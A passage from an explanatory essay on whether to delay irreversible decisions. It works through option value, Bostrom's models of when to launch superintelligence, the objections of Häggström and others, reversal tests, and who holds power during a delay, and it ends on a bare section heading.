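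Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests ways to delay this. Governments could ban some uses of space resources, require international approval for others, or promote norms against a land grab. The rules could take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law or treaty could include a clause allowing travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, since the relevant governments regard rapid space expansion as very unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

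A clause about other stars would not be enough by itself. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them, and then ignore the clause. MacAskill therefore also wants limits on claiming resources inside the solar system.

Delay is difficult because everyone has to take part. Suppose 50 countries and companies can launch settlement missions, and each has a 1% chance per century of breaking a rule against doing so. The rule then has about a 60% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. A long delay would need strong enforcement, which can itself become a form of lock-in. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* accepts this and suggests that humanity may have only a short time to lock in a period of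 reflection. The economist Robin Hanson is a prominent critic of the whole idea. MacAskill would make new rules temporary where people don't yet know the right decision, so that the delay itself can be revised.

Delay also means that people settle space later, and Bostrom calculated in 2003 how much value that might lose. Even if the delay itself lost nothing, waiting would be a mistake if the people who eventually decided were worse than the people who could decide now.

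### Will later people choose better?

A simple way to defer decisions is to save money. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure how to help the far future could set up a fund for later generations to spend. They concede that a future government might misuse the money, but even a 90% chance of this over a century is a risk of only about 2% a year. If the fund earned 5% a year, it would grow about 131-fold in a century. With a 10% chance of still serving its purpose, it would provide an average of about 13 times the original sum for that purpose.

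The fund is a good bet even though it will probably fail, because the worst outcome in this calculation is wasted money. When people leave the whole future to their descendants, the worst outcome is much worse, because the descendants might use their power to do terrible things.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the hope that if space settlement would be bad, later people could decide against it. These people would need better values than ours or a better idea of what settlement would be like. They would also have to act on what they knew, perhaps against strong economic incentives, and stop everyone else from settling. A little progress on each requirement is not enough, because a civilisation that falls short on any one may settle space anyway.

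If people who meet all these conditions settled space, they would probably do it in a fairly good way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with the wrong goals. Those agents would not want to stop, so the option to correct course would be missing in the futures that most need it.

Suppose the future has a 0.5 chance of being good, with a value of +100, and a 0.5 chance of being bad, with a value of −100. Stopping a bad future brings its value to 0. There is a 0.1 chance that the future is bad but the people in charge have the will and the power to stop it, and a 0.4 chance that it is bad and they lack the will, the power, or both.

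| Future | Chance | Value if nobody can stop it | Value in the example | Value if everyone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bad, with people in charge who would stop it | 0.1 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, with people in charge who would not | 0.4 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0 | 10 | 50 |

In the example, the expected value is 50 − 40 = 10. Without the option to stop bad futures it would be 0, so the option is worth 10. Someone who assumed that later people could always change course would value the option at 50, because every bad future could then be stopped.

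The option could also do harm if people used it by mistake. If they stopped one good future in ten, they would lose 5 in expectation, half of what the option is worth, and if they stopped one in five, it would be worth nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it very unlikely that people who held back for altruistic reasons would do so only when settlement was good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give their own example, in which careful reflection is equally likely to lead us to a view focused on preventing harm or to a balanced view that also values creating good things. Independently, the people in charge are equally likely to be good or indifferent. On the harm-focused view, settlement is worth −100 if indifferent people are in charge and −10 if good people are. On the balanced view, it is worth −5 and 100 respectively. If settlement always goes ahead, its average value is −3.75. Good people would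 call it off in the case worth −10, which raises the average to −1.25, so the option to call it off is worth only 2.5. If indifferent people also called off settlement whenever it was bad, the option would be worth 28.75. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's fuller model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth 0.07.

Rozendal reaches the same conclusion about survival. A civilisation wise and coordinated enough to choose extinction for good reasons would probably have a bright future and no need to die out. This counts against some writers' suggestion that humanity should avoid extinction partly because it could still choose to die out later if the future looked bleak.

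Lukas Gloor, in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, objects on behalf of people whose main concern is to prevent very bad outcomes. He argues that if wise, modest and altruistic people end up in control, most of the bad futures will already have been averted. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before they gain control. Gloor therefore thinks that leaving the prevention of terrible futures to later generations would delay it until it was least needed.

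Gloor still thinks option value raises the importance of avoiding extinction "quite a bit", for three reasons. Some risk of terrible outcomes may remain after a long reflection, and the people who emerge from it could reduce that risk. They will also know more about the world and might discover, for example, great suffering that only they can relieve. And if people come to care most about creating good things, that may itself be a sign that the future will contain many of them. Gloor thinks option value isn't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who has only a little confidence in views that prize a great future, but that it becomes an important consideration as that confidence grows.

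### When the objection applies to delay

The objection is strongest against the claim that survival alone keeps humanity's options open. It is weaker against efforts to prevent lock-in, because they can change who ends up in charge. In the first example, suppose a policy kept a dictator from power and so moved a probability of 0.1 from bad futures that nobody would stop to bad futures that people would stop. The expected value would rise from 10 to 20, even if good futures became no more likely.

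Delaying space settlement is somewhere in between. Suppose a vote today on how to divide the stars has a 60% chance of a good result. After a century of reflection, the chance would be 90% if open institutions survived and 20% if a small group had seized power. Waiting is better only if open institutions have more than a 57% chance of surviving the century. Someone who thinks AI will make coups much easier could accept everything Ord says about reflection and still want to vote now.

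MacAskill is not confident that later people will choose well. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, his essay series argues that the best future is a narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately and could well miss. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he adds that the people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that nobody could make them listen to opposing arguments. He therefore has a strong reason to keep power widely spread during any delay, and leaving decisions to the future is poor advice without a plan for who will be in charge.

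### Possibilities nobody has thought of

These estimates all leave out whatever nobody has thought of yet. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. She might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering that she could help bring about the scientific revolution. We may be missing something just as important.

They reply that a person can add a "catchall" to her calculation, a single entry for every possibility she hasn't thought of. It can be rational for her to act on her current best estimates, even though learning more might change them. But the catchall is hard to value. In the first example, the known futures have an expected value of 10. If the catchall has a 10% chance, the total is negative only if the catchall is worth less than −90. If it has a 50% chance, that threshold rises to −10.

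Setting the catchall at zero would assume that unknown benefits and harms cancel out, and the evidence on this is mixed. New technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, which suggests that unknown effects tend to be bad. But people may find it easier to think of reasons against acting than for it, so they may have missed more benefits than harms. Nobody has a good way to weigh these considerations.

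Unawareness does strengthen the case for waiting in one respect. If a planner preserves a forest instead of flooding it, she can still benefit if it turns out to contain something she never thought to look for. The more we expect to discover reasons we haven't yet considered, the more we gain from being able to act on them.

But waiting is also an action with unknown effects. Future people might use the options badly for reasons we can't foresee, or a policy meant to keep options open might close them. For example, a late medieval council that wanted to avoid irreversible change might well have banned the printing press. A ban on space settlement could start a secret race or create an enforcement agency that nobody can control.

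Unawareness is a reason to prefer a step we can revise over one we can't when the two look about equally good. It doesn't determine how long to wait or how much to give up to wait, and it makes precise figures for option value, such as 0.07, hard to trust.

### Which moral views gain from deferral

People gain most from deferring decisions if they think the future could be extremely good, are unsure what would make it so, and trust later people to find out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that deferring is worth a great deal if people doubt their own values but expect their descendants to be wise, and very little if their main doubt is whether their descendants will be altruistic at all.

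For the reasons Gloor gives, people who care mainly about preventing suffering gain little from the promise that later generations will work out the right values. But they have more to fear than to hope for from space settlement, so they may strongly support delaying it, and some would be glad if it never happened. They can therefore support the same treaty as MacAskill while disagreeing with him about its purpose. Gloor advises them to cooperate with people who hold other values and not to make extinction more likely.

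A person-affecting view that counts only the interests of people who already exist gives little weight to the vast future in the first premise. Greaves and MacAskill point out that some broader versions also compare how well off people would be in two futures with similar populations, even if the people were different. On those versions, it matters a great deal whether a tyrant locks in a bad future, although humanity's survival may not matter much.

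People with very unusual values may have the least to gain from leaving decisions to the future. If most of humanity would still reject their ideals after 10,000 years of careful thought, a long reflection would not help them. Their best chance may be to act early, while a small group can still settle the outcome and might happen to agree with them.

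## What is lost for good by waiting

When a society leaves decisions to the future, people with unusual ideals can lose. Anyone who dies during the delay also loses, and nobody can make it up to them afterwards.

The case for delay relies on an asymmetry: we can't undo an irreversible step, but if we wait, we can still take it later. Critics reply that this asymmetry disappears when people die or suffer during the delay in ways the step would have prevented, because taking it later would be too late for them. Each death also ends every option that person had, so anyone who values open options has to count it as a loss of options. If the critics are right, irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to wait, and we have to weigh the losses the step might cause against those the delay will cause.

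This comparison should count only the deaths that the step would have prevented. A superintelligence launched today would not save people who die tomorrow, because new treatments take years to develop and test. But if cures arrive ten years after the launch, postponing the launch by a year postpones the cures by a year, and another year's worth of people die without them. One proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040. At the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 800 million people die in 13 years, although nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could save.

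### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

The planner who waited to learn about her forest gave up only a small benefit each year, but waiting can also do lasting damage. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a government that can cut pollution now, or wait ten years and then decide. Cutting pollution requires spending that nobody can recover, for example on filters for power stations, so the government has a reason to wait until it knows how harmful the pollution is. But pollution released during the wait stays in the environment for decades, which is a reason to act now.

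In Pindyck's example, ending the emissions costs $2 billion. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year. At a discount rate of 4%, ending the emissions prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now. But in ten years the government will learn whether the yearly damage is really $10 or $30 a ton, with each equally likely. If it is $10, ending the emissions costs more than the damage it prevents.

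Waiting saves the government an expected $1.330 billion, because it spends the money later and perhaps never. Waiting also causes an expected $1.243 billion in extra damage, so the government should wait, since doing so leaves it $87 million ahead. If only 1% of the pollution disappeared each year, the extra damage would be $1.492 billion and the government should act now. If none of it ever disappeared, the extra damage would be about $1.86 billion. Deaths resemble this last case because they are also permanent.

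Waiting can still be better when the damage is permanent, though. Suppose pollution disappears at 1% a year but the damage will turn out to be either $40 a ton or nothing. Waiting is then better by $341 million, because there is more to learn and the government might find that it never needed to spend the money. Pindyck also shows that the government has less reason to wait if it can undo its decision. With the original figures, if it could reverse the policy after ten years and recover 90% of the cost, it should act now.

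So the answer depends on how long each kind of harm lasts, how large it is, and how much the government will learn by waiting. With superintelligence, both harms are permanent, because neither an extinct humanity nor the people who die during a delay can be brought back. The decision therefore depends on how likely a disaster is, how many people would die because of a delay, and how much safer the delay would make the launch.

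### An operation on everyone

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes this comparison for people alive today. Bostrom likens AI development to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die anyway without the operation. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, which some critics of AI development use. In response to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

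He adopts the narrow person-affecting view, which counts only existing people. In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence either immediately or never. He estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400.

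Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases the average person's life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, the average person can expect 140 more years with the launch and 40 without it.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. It would be two thirds if life after the launch were also twice as good.

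The highest acceptable risk also falls sharply if people care more about the near future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and an expected 1,400 is worth about 33. That lowers the limit to 44%, even though the medicine works just as well.

Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97% risk. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his calculation is a serious objection to treating a world without superintelligence as safe, because people alive today would still die in that world, only later.

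### How long to wait

A society can also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. Bostrom's next model includes this choice. The risk of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes. The launch time that gives the average person the longest expected life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The average person's yearly risk of dying is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best.

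The formula comes from comparing what people gain and lose by waiting a little longer. If the current risk is p, waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side is the average person's chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well, minus a small amount because people still enjoy their lives while they wait.

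Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces it by five percentage points. The average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so missing a 50% chance of a very long life, which is a loss of about 1.25 percentage points. This is less than the five points she gains, so she should wait. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to about 19%, and the gain from further waiting no longer exceeds the loss.

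These are some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when safety research makes fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little. For example, if a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, waiting a year removes only half a percentage point of risk, while the average person still loses about 1.25 points. Between these extremes, each year of waiting adds enough safety to justify the deaths that occur while waiting, but the launch takes many years to become reasonably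 safe.

Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, but some of his results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk of extinction is 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who don't discount the future should launch immediately. If they discount it at 3% a year, they should wait 29 years. But if life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately even with that discount rate. Nobody knows which of his scenarios we are in, because there is no agreed way to measure how fast safety research reduces the risk.

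The model's death rate is also too high. It is 2.5% a year for everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. With a death rate of 0.8%, people facing a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait about 20 years, until the risk is roughly 6%. The best wait is probably between 9 and 20 years, because most people alive today have a low risk of dying now but will have a much higher one in old age.

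### Moving fast and then pausing

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between its invention and its full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work, and to slow down as they run out of easy improvements.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away. The risk of launching it falls by 10% a year until then, and afterwards at an annual rate of 70% for about three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years, and 2% after that. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the risk is about 30% when AGI arrives, and the best pause is 1.3 years, which brings the risk down to about 15%. If launching today would carry an 80% risk, the best pause is three years.

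Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly but be ready to pause before they deploy it fully. If the best safety research is possible only once AGI exists, reaching AGI sooner also brings the benefits of that research sooner. This reasoning depends on the rates of research progress he assumed. If researchers could learn as much from today's systems, there would be much less reason to hurry.

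It also assumes that somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to make its system safer, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need an agreement among rivals, and if they can't reach one, moving fast may only bring the danger sooner.

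Developers could also use what they learn during the pause to decide when to end it. In another version of the model, they don't know how dangerous their AGI is, but they can run imperfect tests. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing increases the average pause from 1.5 years to about three and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If AGI already exists and safety research advances at the same rates, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because developers can launch early when the results are good. The average risk rises slightly, but the plan is still better overall. This is the economists' argument for learning before an irreversible step, and it favours waiting for evidence over waiting until a set date. The tests are useless if the developers would launch regardless of the results.

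A pause can also close options. Bostrom worries that governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce it, or that AI work might move to secret military programmes. He also describes how a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they would personally prefer to wait a few decades, and the younger people who replace them would have the same reason to wait. A society that meant to keep the option of superintelligence open could lose it this way without ever deciding to.

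### What the calculation leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work on extinction risk, but the 2026 paper dismayed him. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that it considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. The calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations, for example. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

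Bostrom thinks the effects of people's concern for others might roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. That is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but not for people who haven't been born, because they can't have preferences about today's grandparents that would balance our concern for them.

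Bostrom's model also omits what would be lost, beyond the individual lives, if everyone died. He says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent, in the model, to the certain death of a randomly chosen 97% of people. Most of us would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. But that plan would at least leave people who could have children, remember the dead and continue what they had begun, whereas extinction would end all of that too.

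In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader suggests that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answers that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible outlook, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. Another participant defends the focus on existing people, noting that birth rates are falling and that nearly all political debate is about the living.

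This evidence suggests that people care less about distant generations than about themselves, but they may still care somewhat. Even moderate concern changes the result. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, suppose a woman values humanity's survival, whether or not she lives to see it, as much as 1,400 more years of her own life. She should want to wait about 17 years instead of nine, until the risk is 8%. If she values it ten times as much, she should want to wait about 39 years, until the risk is below 1%.

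Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for herself, but a launch would expose everyone to the danger, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the online discussion by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

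Comparing a launch to surgery is appealing in large part because a patient can refuse surgery, whereas a launch could kill people who never agreed to the risk. A delay arguably lacks consent too, because nobody asks the dying whether they agree to wait, but it leaves people with roughly the lives they already expected.

### Whose interests count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had considered the same trade-off from an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. As he now summarises the paper, even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction. If a surviving civilisation would flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for it. In a 2013 passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom valued a reduction of one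 millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million lives.

Many impersonal views also attach less importance to the deaths that occur during a delay. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) explains that, if only total welfare matters, the choice between extending people's lives and replacing them with new people depends on which produces more welfare. On such a view, nothing is lost overall if an old man dies and a child is born who will be as well off, for as long, as he would have been. The objection to waiting depends on rejecting this view and treating each person as irreplaceable.

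The table below uses the timing model to show how much the choice of view matters. In every row, a launch today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. The last row counts only humanity's survival and assumes that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year.

| Whose interests count | Yearly chance of losing what counts | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
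|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 5 years left | 20% | 65% (already below this) | None |
| The average person, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 13% | 13 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |

All of these answers use the same forecast of AI risk. A person with five years left to live and a defender of humanity's long-term future could agree on every fact and still disagree about a delay of nearly four decades.

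The losses from waiting are a serious problem for the claim that keeping options open is neutral. The usual argument for the goal is that everyone needs open options, whatever they want. But a long delay doesn't keep options open for a person with five years left to live, who will die before it ends. Defenders of the delay can appeal to her concern for her grandchildren or for humanity, but they can't say that she needs it for her own purposes. An early launch isn't neutral either, because it gives little or no weight to people who might never be born if it goes wrong.

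Bostrom adds that people who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. A policy that gives priority to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay. He rejects the objection that old people's deaths count for less because they have already had a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. They evidently didn't think they had lived long enough. The study didn't measure what risk they would accept on behalf of everyone else.

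### Benefits that don't need superintelligence

Fewer people die because of waiting if they can get some of the benefits of AI without taking the risk. They already can in some areas of medicine. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists read some of the women's mammograms with the help of AI, and two radiologists read each of the others without it. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and AI did not increase false alarms. For every 1,000 women with breast cancer, screening with AI would therefore detect the cancer in about 67 more of them.

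A program that reads mammograms doesn't need to plan, act on its own or understand anything else. A government could ban the development of superintelligence and still put such a program in every hospital. Delaying the program would also do permanent harm, because a woman may die if doctors find her cancer too late, but the program poses no risk of extinction to weigh against that harm. The case for delaying superintelligence therefore doesn't justify delaying AI in general.

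Better screening would replace only a small part of what Bostrom hopes for, because most of his 1,400 years come from stopping the effects of ageing. Suppose medicine without superintelligence raised the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80. If the only choice were to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. But if people could choose when to launch, and a 50% risk fell by a tenth each year, they should wait about 15 years instead of nine, because fewer of them would die in the meantime.

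In a more dramatic example, Bostrom says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us could expect to live to see it. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. But he doesn't estimate its probability or include it in his main results, so they favour an early launch more than they would if he included it.

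It isn't clear how far the benefits can be separated from the danger. Curing ageing might take many specialised tools, or it might take a system that can run a whole research programme. The abilities that make such a system useful could also make it dangerous. Bostrom mentions a possible compromise, in which people use AGI for particular purposes such as medicine before deploying it fully. This would save lives during a pause if researchers could keep the system confined while it worked.

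### The cost of delay at the welfare office

The invented welfare state has a similar choice, with much less at stake. Suppose that 500,000 people apply for benefits each year, and that its caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of them while AI agents would wrongly refuse 1%. If the state delays handing the work to the agents for two years, it will wrongly refuse 10,000 more people than the agents would have.

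The state can correct some of these mistakes later by paying what it owes, but it can't give a family back the home they lost because the money didn't come, or undo the months a sick man spent without heating. A minister who says waiting keeps every option open has overlooked these people.

But the state could avoid both a delay and a permanent handover by making the handover now and keeping its 400 caseworkers, so that it could reverse the decision later. If a failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to reverse it.

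## Who gains while options are kept open

The people who govern a society, own its largest companies and control its computers usually keep their power during a delay. Critics of keeping options open object that the goal reflects a bias towards the way things are and that it serves those now in power. These objections need separate arguments. An unbiased person could recommend a delay that happens to keep a dictator in office, and someone irrationally attached to the present could recommend one that benefits nobody in particular.

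### The reversal test

People often seem to prefer an arrangement simply because it is the one they have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers used to very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

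Bostrom and Ord suspected that the same bias distorts moral judgements. Their main example is a safe treatment that would raise everyone's intelligence. Suppose a woman thinks this treatment would make society worse off. To apply the *reversal test*, we ask her whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes that today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it. She could be right, but it would be a coincidence if today's level were one of the few such levels among so many possible ones. Unless she can give a reason for her belief, we should suspect bias.

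There is sometimes a good reason to keep things as they are. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we would have to replace our clothes, vehicles and buildings. Someone can oppose the change because of these transition costs without thinking that today's average height is ideal. Risk can also be a reason to oppose a change, but Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty alone is not enough, because the change may also turn out better than expected. The expected losses have to be larger than the expected gains.

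The *double reversal test* takes such reasons into account together. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, but doctors can offset the damage with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before it came. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. People who would let the poison disappear are accepting the same outcome they would have reached by taking the treatment when there was no poison, and they have already allowed for its risks and transition costs.

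### Testing a delay to AI

Bostrom and Ord observe that "the status quo" can mean either the present value of a quantity or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. These differ for AI because it is improving quickly. A delay would preserve today's level of AI but interrupt its current pace of improvement, so the result of the test depends on whether we apply it to the level or the pace. Designers of cautious AI agents have the same trouble choosing a baseline.

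A supporter of delay easily passes the test when it is applied to the pace of AI progress. She thinks faster progress would be worse and slower progress better, so she isn't defending the present pace. The test is harder to pass for someone who opposes every proposal to slow AI down, would also object to speeding it up, and can't explain why the pace that a few competing companies happen to have reached is the right one.

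The level of AI is a harder case for her. If she wants to hold AI at today's level, we can ask whether she would prefer less capable AI. She may well not, since she would lose the programs that help radiologists find cancers. If not, she thinks a change in either direction would be bad, and she has to explain why. For example, suppose that building superintelligence now has a 70% chance of a result worth 20 and a 30% chance of a disaster worth −100, for an expected value of −16. Going back to weaker AI would be worth −5. Staying put, worth 0, is then the best choice, even though there is nothing special about today's level.

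This reason for waiting can stop applying. In the example, building superintelligence becomes worthwhile once the risk of disaster falls below one in six, or about 17%. At a risk of 10%, its expected value is 8. If the supporter of delay still wants to wait then, without a new reason, we can start to suspect bias.

The double reversal test works in a similar way. Suppose an earthquake is about to close many of the factories that make advanced chips, which will halve the pace of AI progress for ten years. Governments could offset this by funding a permanent improvement in how companies train their models. Someone who thinks today's pace is right should want them to. When the factories reopen, progress will be twice as fast as now. If she would let that happen, she has a strong reason to want the improvement today, even without an earthquake. A consistent supporter of delay avoids this conclusion,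 because she would have welcomed the slower decade.

The tests are more awkward for people who play down the harm done during a delay. In a report that Bostrom and Ord discuss, the US President's Council on Bioethics expressed doubts about much longer lives but did not want to shorten present ones. Anyone who thinks the years people lose waiting for better medicine don't matter, because we already live long enough, should explain why our current lifespan happens to be the right one.

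Superintelligence may be too large a change for these tests to be very informative. Bostrom and Ord admit that the tests are less conclusive for very large changes, since the best point is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that people can meet its burden of proof in a way they overlooked. Status quo bias is therefore a weak general objection to delaying AI, though it may well explain why some people want a delay.

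### Who decides when the delay ends

A delay can be unbiased and still serve the powerful. To find out whether it does, we can ask who holds the options during the delay, who can prolong it, and who loses from it.

Suppose the invented welfare state suspends the handover to AI agents until the ministry, the caseworkers' union and the state auditor all agree that it is safe. Until then, the ministry and its 4,000 caseworkers run the system. The union can prolong the suspension by withholding its agreement, and its members keep their jobs while the suspension lasts. The delay harms applicants whom the caseworkers wrongly refuse but the agents would have approved. The caseworkers may be sincere in their doubts about the agents, but they have a large stake in the decision.

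In AI, a few countries hold most of the options. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves 5% for everyone else. If governments banned the construction of new capacity, these shares would stay roughly the same while the ban lasted. The leaders would give up the chance to extend their lead, but countries that had planned to catch up would be kept behind them.

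The rule for ending a delay can matter more than anyone's opinion about safety. Suppose ten governments are deciding whether to go ahead, and each independently has an 80% chance of being in favour. If every government has a veto, the chance that the delay ends is 11%. If seven votes are enough, it is 88%. If any government can go ahead alone, the delay is almost certain to end. A government that gains from the delay will want a veto, and it can defend one by saying that such a grave decision needs everyone's consent.

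### Would a long reflection need a world government?

The long reflection, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, raises these questions on the largest scale. Robin Hanson criticized the idea in 2021, arguing that irreversible change is ordinary. Many people make small choices that point the same way, and after a few decades the result is extremely hard to undo. A language can die out, for example, because thousands of parents separately decide to raise their children in another one. Governments might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic by controlling a few dangerous activities. To prevent gradual change for centuries, they would need to coordinate far more closely and intrusively, and Hanson thought this would deserve the name "world government".

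Stocker (2020) raised similar doubts earlier, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He expected that many individuals and groups would have to give up short-term gains, and that making them do so would require authoritarian institutions. He also doubted that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asked why humanity would ever want to stop if it could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years.

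Hanson feared that a static world of debate might not end, because people would get used to it and many would come to see it as the proper way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so, possibly forever. A static world could be bearable, since most people in history lived in societies that changed slowly. That makes Hanson's fear more plausible, because people rarely overthrow an arrangement they find bearable.

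In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord warned that a world with a single point of control could make an existential catastrophe more likely, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. He guessed that humanity could protect itself better with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", enough to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

Ord's minimal constraints might be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and Hanson agrees that preventing a few specific dangers takes much less coordination. But these constraints would not stop languages from dying or customs from changing, so many options would still close. Ord also wanted humanity to be confident of its direction before it took steps such as genetically improving human biology, and enforcing that would mean watching clinics and parents everywhere. Defenders of the long reflection must therefore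 either accept narrow rules and a good deal of irreversible drift, or try to stop the drift and create the kind of authority that Hanson describes. A ban on a few large steps, such as settling other star systems, is a narrow rule and much easier to defend.

A narrow rule can still last too long if a small group can block its repeal. In his essay for Forethought on how to improve the future, MacAskill proposes making new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He also gives the example of Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, whose founding countries began with interim agreements. They started negotiating a permanent settlement five years later, and it took effect four years after that. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other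 than the United States to join.

If a ban has an expiry date, a veto can end it instead of keeping it in place. If all ten governments in the earlier example had to agree to renew a ban, and each had an 80% chance of agreeing, the ban would have only an 11% chance of surviving its first renewal. A small group could then end it too early. Renewal by a majority would avoid both problems, provided the majority could make the others comply.

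### Slowing down from the front

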